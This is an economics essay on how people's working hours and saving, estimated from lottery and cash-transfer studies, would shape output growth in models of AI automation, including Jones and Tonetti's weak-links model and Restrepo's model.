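A value of η between 1 and 2 is reasonable on this evidence. These studies give no strong reason to reject the common choice of η = 1.

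In the earlier AK example, a household that owned capital halved its working week in about 28 years. Halving it would take 57 years with η = 1 and φ = 0.25, or about 21 if the American lottery results applied. How soon owners of capital stop working is therefore much less certain than whether they eventually do.

The same numbers help to determine how people who live on their pay respond to a lasting wage cut. The Marshallian elasticity measures this response, and equals the Hicksian elasticity minus the earnings lost per unit of unearned income. With a Hicksian elasticity between 0.2 and 0.55 and lost earnings between 0.11 and 0.40, it could be between about −0.2 and 0.45. A value near zero fits the stability of American hours since the Second World War, while the decline in hours elsewhere suggests a slightly negative value. For example, if hours fell by 0.4 per cent a year while wages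 grew by 2 per cent, and wages were the only cause, the elasticity would be −0.2.

Even at the top of this range, output in the constant-elasticity version of Barkan's model would fall by less than 2 per cent.

### Spending and saving

Lottery and cash-transfer studies also show whether people save as growth models assume. An extra $950 a month for three years adds up to $34,200. With no interest, someone who spread this evenly over the next 40 years would spend about $855 a year and save more than nine tenths of each payment. She would also spread out the reduction in her work, earning perhaps $140 a year less for the rest of her life instead of $1,800 a year less for three years.

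Participants in the trial behaved very differently. Vivalt and colleagues put the effect on net worth between a loss of $2,000 and a gain of $5,000, so recipients saved at most about 15 per cent of the extra money. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, by Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, finds that measured spending rose by at least $300 a month. Of the money not recorded as spent or saved, some was probably spending that the surveys missed, and much of the rest made up for lower earnings.

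This is a problem for models in which every worker who foresees automation builds up savings. Someone with unpaid bills may have better uses for money today than preparing for a loss of wages in ten years, even if she is certain it will happen. She would respond more like the person in the earlier example who could not borrow against future income. However, we can learn little from the trial about savers with high incomes, who finance much of an economy's investment.

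Recipients searched harder for work in the final year, and the employment gap narrowed towards the end of the payments. They apparently planned for the loss of income only a few months ahead, whereas some growth models assume decades of foresight.

### When employers want fewer workers

Employment can also fall when nobody has chosen to work less, and in recessions this effect can be large. Chetty and colleagues note that changes in the number of people with jobs account for about five sixths of the change in total hours over the business cycle. Employment among men aged 25 to 55 moves about as much as everyone else's, yet these men hardly respond to temporary changes in pay. Most people who lose their jobs in a recession would presumably have stayed at the going wage.

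Measured elasticities can be used to estimate how much of a fall in employment might be voluntary. In Korinek, Jones and colleagues' extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 per cent lower in 2030 than it would be without AI. About 3 per cent of those workers would leave the labour force if the participation elasticity were 0.25, and 0.4 per cent if it were 0.03. Overall unemployment in the scenario is 11.9 per cent, so layoffs would reduce employment far more than voluntary withdrawal in the first few years.

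The same calculation makes it doubtful that lower pay was the main reason participation among American men aged 20 to 59 fell by 4.6 percentage points between 1980 and 2019. Even with an elasticity of 0.25, that fall would require wages about 19 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, and the elasticity for most of these men is probably much smaller. Fewer job offers, poor health or income from other sources may explain more of the fall than lower pay does.

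The cause of a fall in employment is harder to identify for young people in occupations exposed to AI. With a participation elasticity of 0.25, wages would have to fall by 34 per cent for workers' choices to explain a 10 per cent fall in their employment in these occupations. But young people can take a job in another occupation instead, so the supply of workers to a single occupation responds more to wages than overall participation does. Data on vacancies and applications would help to separate employers' decisions from workers' choices. If vacancies fell while applications per vacancy rose, employers would be the likelier cause. If employers kept advertising and fewer people applied, young workers would be avoiding the career, as they do in Asriyan and colleagues' model.

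The distinction matters for growth models because higher pay or lower taxes on earnings could bring back people who had withdrawn, but would do little for people whom no employer wanted to hire at the existing wage.

### Values for a growth model

The ranges below are wider than those from any single study. Where the sources disagree, the values in the middle column are closer to estimates from studies with random assignment or natural experiments.

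| Parameter | Reasonable starting value | Plausible range | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch elasticity, total hours (φ) | 0.25 | 0 to 0.9 | Elminejad and colleagues; Chetty and colleagues |
| Frisch elasticity, participation only | 0.05 | 0 to 0.3 | Elminejad and colleagues; Chetty and colleagues |
| Hicksian elasticity, total hours | 0.2 | 0 to 0.6 | Chetty and colleagues; calculated from φ and η |
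| Earnings lost per unit of unearned income | 0.25 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Cesarini and colleagues; Vivalt and colleagues; Golosov and colleagues |
| Change in employment for a 1% rise in income | −0.2% | −0.3% to 0 | Corinth and Mayhew; Vivalt and colleagues |
| Marshallian elasticity | 0 | −0.2 to 0.45 | Calculated from Hicksian elasticities of 0.2 to 0.55 and the income effects |
| η in the worker's condition | 1 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.7 | Calculated from income effects |

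Fixing φ and η also fixes the Hicksian and Marshallian elasticities and the income effect, so a modeller cannot choose each row independently.

### From small changes to a collapse in wages

All of these estimates come from economies where most adults could live on their pay. A model of full automation may need to predict what people would do if wages fell permanently by 90 per cent, and a constant elasticity gives implausible answers for so large a fall. With a participation elasticity of 0.25, 56 per cent of workers would keep working for a tenth of their former pay. The true share would probably be much lower if they had a decent basic income, and much higher if they had no other income.

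Chetty and colleagues explain that a participation elasticity depends on how many people have a reservation wage close to the current wage. Tax reforms can therefore show how many workers would leave if pay fell by a few per cent, but not how many would leave if it halved. If a welfare system paid the equivalent of 8 an hour, for example, employment might hardly change as wages fell from 20 to 12 and then drop steeply as they approached 8. To study that range, a modeller would have to describe the welfare system and people's other income rather than rely on one elasticity.

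Temporary payments may also understate the effect of permanent ones. Someone whose guaranteed income ends in three years has good reason to keep a job that would be hard to get back, whereas someone with a lifelong income could leave it for good. Corinth and Mayhew urge caution about applying the pilots' results to a permanent, nationwide scheme, partly because even the best of them took place during or soon after the COVID-19 pandemic.

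The experiments also changed the incomes of only a few thousand people in labour markets of millions, so employers had no reason to redesign jobs for them. If everybody received a large income from capital or the government, many more people would want a three-day week, and firms that needed workers would have to offer one. Free time might also become more attractive when friends and relatives had more of it. Hours could then fall by more than the trials suggest, although any shortage of workers for human-only tasks would raise their pay and draw some of them back.

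## The effect on superexponential growth

If everyone works 10 per cent less, output immediately falls by roughly 10 per cent times the labour share. That is 6 per cent when workers receive 60 per cent of income, and 1 per cent when they receive 10 per cent. If machines can do every job, automation drives the labour share towards zero, and changes in hours soon have little effect on output. If production still requires tasks that only people can do, the labour share could rise, in which case changes in hours would affect output more than they do today.

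People also tend to cut their hours most when doing so reduces output least. With η = 1, a household that owns all the capital chooses hours that depend only on the labour share. If its Frisch elasticity is 0.25 and the labour share falls from 60 to 10 per cent, the household works 30 per cent less, but this lowers output by only about 3.5 per cent. If the labour share instead rises to 90 per cent, the household works 8 per cent more.

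Saving matters as long as someone has to pay for machines. The effects of saving and hours worked on growth can be worked out in three simple cases: machines improve at a steady rate, output pays for research, or production still needs people. The numbers are illustrations chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not forecasts.

### Machines that improve at a steady rate

If output is Y = AK and A grows at the rate g, capital grows at sA − d and output at g + sA − d, where s is the saving rate and d is the depreciation rate. Growth therefore speeds up as A rises. With s = 0.25, d = 0.05, g = 10 per cent and A = 0.4, output grows by 15 per cent a year. After about seven years, A has doubled and output grows by 25 per cent a year.

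If people work or save less before automation and the capital stock is 10 per cent smaller as a result, output stays 10 per cent below its original path permanently, because A is unchanged and capital grows at the same rate as it otherwise would. As growth speeds up, this gap amounts to a shorter delay. The economy is about a year behind when output grows by 10 per cent a year, and about 2.5 months behind when it grows by 50 per cent.

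The same reasoning covers people who stop working altogether. If E is the number of machines that could replace the whole workforce, output is A(K + E). Without depreciation, K + E grows at the rate sA. If everybody stopped working when the labour share was 10 per cent, output would drop by 10 per cent and stay 10 per cent below the path it would otherwise have followed. If they stopped when the share was 60 per cent, output would be 60 per cent lower, which is equivalent to losing nine years of growth at 10 per cent a year but less than two at 50 per cent. The 8.6 per cent fall in output in Barkan's milder case would set output back by less than a year if growth were 10 per cent a year.

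A lasting change in saving has a larger effect. If the saving rate s rises from 0.25 to 0.30, capital reaches any given growth rate at a value of A that is a sixth lower. A reaches that lower value ln(1.2)/g years sooner, which is 1.8 years if A grows by 10 per cent a year and 9.1 years if it grows by 2 per cent. If s instead falls to 0.20, capital reaches the same growth rate 2.2 years later when A grows by 10 per cent a year.

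The Euler equation gives an idea of how much saving might vary. If a household follows it, its saving rate approaches 1/η as A rises, which is 50 per cent with η = 2 and 37 per cent with η = 2.7. With g at 10 per cent, the lower saving rate delays growth by three years, but growth accelerates in both cases.

Output growth would not accelerate if all investment came out of wages. Capital could then grow only as fast as the wage, which rises at rate g here, and output growth would settle at about 2g.

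### Output that pays for research

A finite-time singularity becomes possible when output also improves the technology. A compact way to write this is

dK/dt = sK^p, with p above 1

Capital grows at the rate sK^(p−1), which rises with K. Starting from K0, it becomes infinite after

T = K0^(1−p) / ((p−1)s)

With p = 1.2 and initial growth of 10 per cent a year, T is 50 years.

Starting with 10 per cent less capital lengthens the time to the singularity by 2 per cent, or about 13 months. The economy takes that long to build the missing capital, then follows the original path 13 months late. Because the growth rate keeps rising, the gap in capital widens from 10 per cent initially to 19 per cent after 25 years and 40 per cent after 40 years. When A improved by itself, the gap stayed at 10 per cent because having less capital did not slow the technology.

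Raising the saving rate s from 0.25 to 0.30 shortens the wait by 17 per cent, from 50 years to just under 42. The extra saving adds to capital every year, whereas the missing capital is a one-time loss.

Whether p is above 1 depends mainly on how much of production can grow through investment. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review the arguments for and against growth of 30 per cent a year. They write output as AK^β, where K includes AI workers and β measures how much output rises when K does. They use an estimate from American data that research adds about 0.32 to the returns, even though ideas get harder to find. With that addition, growth accelerates towards a singularity if β is above 0.68.

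In a Cobb-Douglas economy with constant returns, this means that the inputs that investment cannot increase must together earn less than 32 per cent of income. Human work at 60 per cent is far above this limit. If human work earned 10 per cent and land 5 per cent, β would be 0.85 and the total 1.17. Working fewer hours doesn't change these shares in such an economy, so it could delay a singularity but not prevent one.

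Erdil and Besiroglu concede that the returns to research might be lower, or might fall as technology advances, so they also calculate how fast output could grow with no technical progress, just by building more AI workers. At 2023 hardware prices, and with one estimate of how much computing the human brain does, an AI system that replaces a worker costs about $15,000. A saving rate of 20 per cent is then enough for growth of 30 per cent a year. Growth is proportional to the saving rate in this calculation, so saving 10 per cent would give 15 per cent growth.

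The result is much more sensitive to the cost of an AI worker than to any likely saving response. If the brain does ten times as much computing, the cost is $150,000, and the economy would have to save its entire output to grow by 30 per cent. But hardware prices were halving about every 2.5 years, and after ten years at that pace the required saving rate would fall to 14 per cent. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies and mostly ignores depreciation. If machines and AI systems lost 30 per cent of their value each year, the required rate in the original case would double to 40 per cent.

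Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could either raise or lower saving. Their saving thresholds are within the range of what countries have saved, so a moderate fall in saving would slow growth without returning it to today's rates.

### Production that still needs people

Human-only tasks change the role of hours completely. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between machine tasks and human-only tasks is one half, and write

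1/Y = 1/M + 1/H

M is what the economy could produce if machines were the only limit, and H is what it could produce if human work were the only limit. H is proportional to hours worked, and output, Y, can never exceed H. With this elasticity, the labour share is Y/H. In the table, H is 20 and machines improve tenfold at each step.

| M | Output | Labour share | Loss from a 10% cut in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
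| 2 | 1.8 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 10.0 | 50% | 5.3% |
| 200 | 18.2 | 91% | 9.2% |
| 2,000 | 19.8 | 99% | 9.9% |

As machines improve, each lost hour of work reduces output by more. Output may grow superexponentially in the table's early rows, but close to the limit it grows only if people work more, get better at their tasks or machines take over some of those tasks. Extra saving has almost no effect there because capital is already abundant.

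People who become rich could hold output back by working less. However, the pay for human-only tasks also rises as they become scarce. With η = 1.5 and a Frisch elasticity of 0.25, a worker who lives on her wage works 19 per cent less after it rises tenfold, and output near the limit rises about eightfold instead of tenfold. The effect would be larger if the people with the right skills also owned a lot of capital. Total hours could also mislead, because if only a few thousand people were qualified for an essential task, their early retirement could matter more than millions of people leaving other jobs.

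Withdrawal gives firms a reason to automate the task. In the second row, a 10 per cent cut in hours raises the wage by 11 per cent. If machines that could do the task were getting 10 per cent cheaper each year, firms would adopt them about a year sooner. In the third row, the wage rises by only 2 per cent, because it already nearly equals what an hour of work adds to the limit. A higher wage also can't lead firms to automate the task if the law reserves it for people.

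### Weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat every task as essential. They call tasks weak links, because a shortage in any one of them limits the whole, and they set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Firms do each task with capital or labour, whichever is cheaper. Output pays for research, which improves machines faster than people and so leads to more automation. The long run depends on the last few tasks:

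- If machines eventually do all of them, output becomes proportional to capital, whose productivity keeps rising, and growth explodes.
- If people always have to do some, capital's share of income falls to zero. Output per person then grows only as fast as people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year.
- If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth can either explode or settle at a constant rate.

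Growth starts slowly even on the explosive paths. If machines improve at the rate they have across American business as a whole, growth rises only from 2 to 2.5 per cent by 2075. If all machines improved as fast as those in the computer industry, growth would pass 6 per cent by 2030 and approach 10 per cent by 2040. Income would become infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always needed people.

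In the model, the workforce grows by 1 per cent a year and investment is fixed at 20 per cent of output, so neither hours nor the saving rate responds to automation. Its equations still imply that if people always had to do some tasks, a 10 per cent cut in hours would eventually lower output by 10 per cent. If hours fell gradually as wages rose, growth would also be lower. With a Marshallian elasticity of −0.2, at the bottom of the plausible range, wage growth of 0.5 per cent a year would reduce hours by 0.1 per cent a year, so output per person would grow by 0.4 per cent a year.

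Hours matter even more when human tasks keep shrinking but never disappear. Long-run growth in output per worker is then

Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is the growth of the workforce and Φ the strength of the feedback from output to research, automation and more output. The formula holds while Φ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti put it at 0.95 for business as a whole, which gives 19 per cent a year, although the economy takes a very long time to get there. If each worker's hours fell by 0.5 per cent a year, total human work would grow half as fast, and the long-run growth of output per hour would halve to 9.5 per cent. A one-off cut of 10 per cent would eventually put the economy ten and a half years behind, because that is how long a workforce growing by 1 per cent a year takes to make up the missing hours.

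If Φ is above 1, growth explodes even if the workforce doesn't grow. Φ is 2.06 for machines that improve like those in the computer industry, so a fall in hours worked would delay the explosion but not prevent it.

These results depend heavily on a few numbers. Φ would rise above 1 for business as a whole if capital's long-run share of income were 38 per cent instead of 36. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate how many tasks machines did in each decade. If the true pace was half that estimate, their approximate formula gives a Φ of about 0.57 and long-run growth of 1.3 per cent a year, all else equal. They describe the paper as preliminary.

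There is better evidence that tasks are complements. The share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent, although computing power increased enormously, as expected when more of one input makes the others scarcer. This supports an elasticity below 1 but doesn't show that any task will always need a person.

### How soon human tasks slow growth

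Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth accelerates only once machines do the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. By contrast, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the GATE model can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks. If they assume that workers cannot change tasks, that investors are uncertain and that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, growth still reaches 12 per cent when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks.

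Much of the gap comes from the elasticity, which is about 0.6 in GATE and 0.3 in the weak-links model. Suppose people initially do every task, and machines then take over 95 per cent of them with unlimited productivity. At an elasticity of 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold if workers stay with their original tasks and 72-fold if they all move to the remaining ones. At GATE's value, the corresponding increases are 100-fold and 2,000-fold. Whether displaced workers can retrain could therefore matter more than whether they work 35 or 40 hours a week.

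GATE also relies on far more AI investment than is taking place. Its planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho call its default forecast of 23 per cent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, so the model's timing deserves little weight.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about the weak-links paper, gives growth of 13 per cent by 2040 in its fastest scenario, compared with 9.6 per cent in the March draft. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than the paper allows.

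Human-only tasks can also allow very fast growth before stopping it. Erdil and Besiroglu think such tasks could plausibly block growth of 30 per cent a year if people had to keep a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity were one third. By their formula, output would still rise eightfold as machines took over the rest, which is 11 per cent a year if spread over 20 years.

### Restrepo's economy that does not need workers

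In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless the economy does more of that work or its value rises without limit. Growing food and producing energy are likely examples. Supplementary work is useful, but output can grow without more of it. His examples include hospitality, crafts and the work of academic economists.

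He assumes that a finite amount of computing power can replace any kind of human work, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Machines then end up doing all bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, because using computers for it would be a waste. If all work is a bottleneck, output approaches

Y = A (Q + human work measured in computing power)

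Q is the economy's computing power, and each person counts as the computing power needed to replace her. Her wage equals what that computing power could produce elsewhere. Her wage stops growing while output continues to rise, so labour's share of income falls to zero.

Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas in his future "we would not be missed". That future is the end of the process. If half of all workers left when the labour share was 50 per cent, output would fall by a quarter, and at a labour share of 10 per cent it would fall by 5 per cent. Judging by his figures for computing power, even a 50 per cent labour share seems some way off. He puts the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. To match eight billion brains, computing power would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold,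 which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year.

Restrepo agrees with Jones and Tonetti that if machines can do everything production needs, the labour share goes to zero and a fall in hours hardly matters. They disagree about the tasks that stay with people. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model, every task is essential, so the remaining human tasks become increasingly valuable and limit growth. In Restrepo's model, tasks that only people do must be supplementary, because if one became valuable enough, somebody would pay for the computers to do it.

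Running a kindergarten is one of Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people seem likely to do for decades. A shortage of teachers would limit the whole economy if parents insisted on human teachers and could not do their own jobs without kindergartens, but not if some parents accepted AI teachers or looked after their children themselves because they no longer had to work. Restrepo expects that enough computing power could make up for a missing human touch. That may be right about the quality of a service, but more computing power doesn't help where the law requires a person or where people value a service because a person provides it.

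Growth in Restrepo's model is exponential, with no singularity, because he sets the growth of computing power from outside the model. Saving has no effect on growth in his results for the same reason. When computers also do research, output grows faster than computing power. With research returns of 0.32 and computing power growing by 20 per cent a year, output would grow by 26 per cent. If people instead paid for new computers with a constant share of output, the model would behave like dK/dt = sK^p with p = 1.32, so growth would be superexponential.

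### Missing steady states, diverging utility and land

Few models let households choose their hours and saving while growth accelerates without end. The usual method doesn't work in this case, as Maresca found with Barkan's technology. It requires a steady state after the change, in which quantities such as capital and consumption per worker grow at constant rates.

Superexponential growth can also make households' total utility infinite, so a planner cannot use it to compare saving plans. The planner adds up the utility of every future year, giving later years less weight. With η = 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption. If A grows by 10 per cent a year, that logarithm eventually grows by about 10 per cent a year too, while discounting at 1 per cent reduces its weight by only 1 per cent a year, so the sum is infinite. With η above 1, utility has an upper limit and the sum stays finite.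 Setting η = 1 is convenient in ordinary growth models, but it cannot describe how people would save here. If output becomes infinite at a definite date, the model also cannot describe what happens after that date.

Maresca suggests adding land, which would make growth exponential again, as in Trammell and Korinek's framework. If land earns a share v of income and the rest goes to machines, output is

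Y = X^v (AK)^(1−v)

where X is the amount of land. With A growing at the rate g, output growth settles at g(1−v)/v. If A grows by 2 per cent a year, that is 38 per cent when v is 0.05 and 8 per cent when it is 0.2. Growth may accelerate for decades before it settles.

Adding land to the model ends the acceleration in growth, but saving still affects when output reaches a given level. Although a permanent rise in the saving rate from 25 to 30 per cent no longer changes long-run growth, it raises output until the economy is ln(1.2)/g years ahead of its old path. This lead is 9.1 years when g is 2 per cent, the same as in the model without land.

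Wages are more likely to fall when land is scarce. In Barkan's model, steady progress in the old technology would eventually raise wages, because machines take only capital away from it. Maresca points out that machines would also take land. Once machines use land more profitably than people do, landowners would not keep using it for the old technology.

The same problem weakens one of Restrepo's more reassuring results, that total wages never fall below their level before AI. He argues that a group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If land is scarce, its workers would have to compete with machines for it. Restrepo acknowledges this and says that combined income from wages and land would still rise, but many workers own no land.

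Resource limits could be far above current output. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world could use roughly a thousand times as much energy as it does now and build on nearly a hundred times as much land. Output could therefore grow about a hundredfold without using either more efficiently. At a growth rate of 30 per cent a year, that would take less than 18 years.

### Responses compared

The sizes below are illustrations from the three cases. "Steady progress" means A grows by 10 per cent a year, and "research feedback" means p = 1.2 with initial growth of 10 per cent.

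| Response | Effect on growth | Illustrative size | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| People work 10% less, and machines can do every task | Small delay | Output 1% lower at a labour share of 10% | The labour share keeps falling |
| People work 10% less, and some tasks always need a person | Lower limit on output | Output up to 10% lower | Those tasks are essential and nobody can automate them |
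| People work or save more beforehand and build up 10% more capital | Faster | About a year gained when output grows by 10% a year | Workers foresee automation and can save |
| The saving rate rises from 25% to 30% for good | Faster | 1.8 years gained with steady progress; wait for the singularity 17% shorter with research feedback | Owners reinvest their income |
| The saving rate falls from 25% to 20% for good | Slower | 2.2 years lost with steady progress; wait for the singularity 25% longer with research feedback | People who expect to be rich spend more now |
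| People save only out of wages | No superexponential growth | Growth settles at about 2g with steady progress | No owner keeps reinvesting |
| People leave human tasks and wages rise by 11% | Faster automation | Adoption about a year earlier if machine costs fall by 10% a year | Machines can do the task and do not already set the wage |
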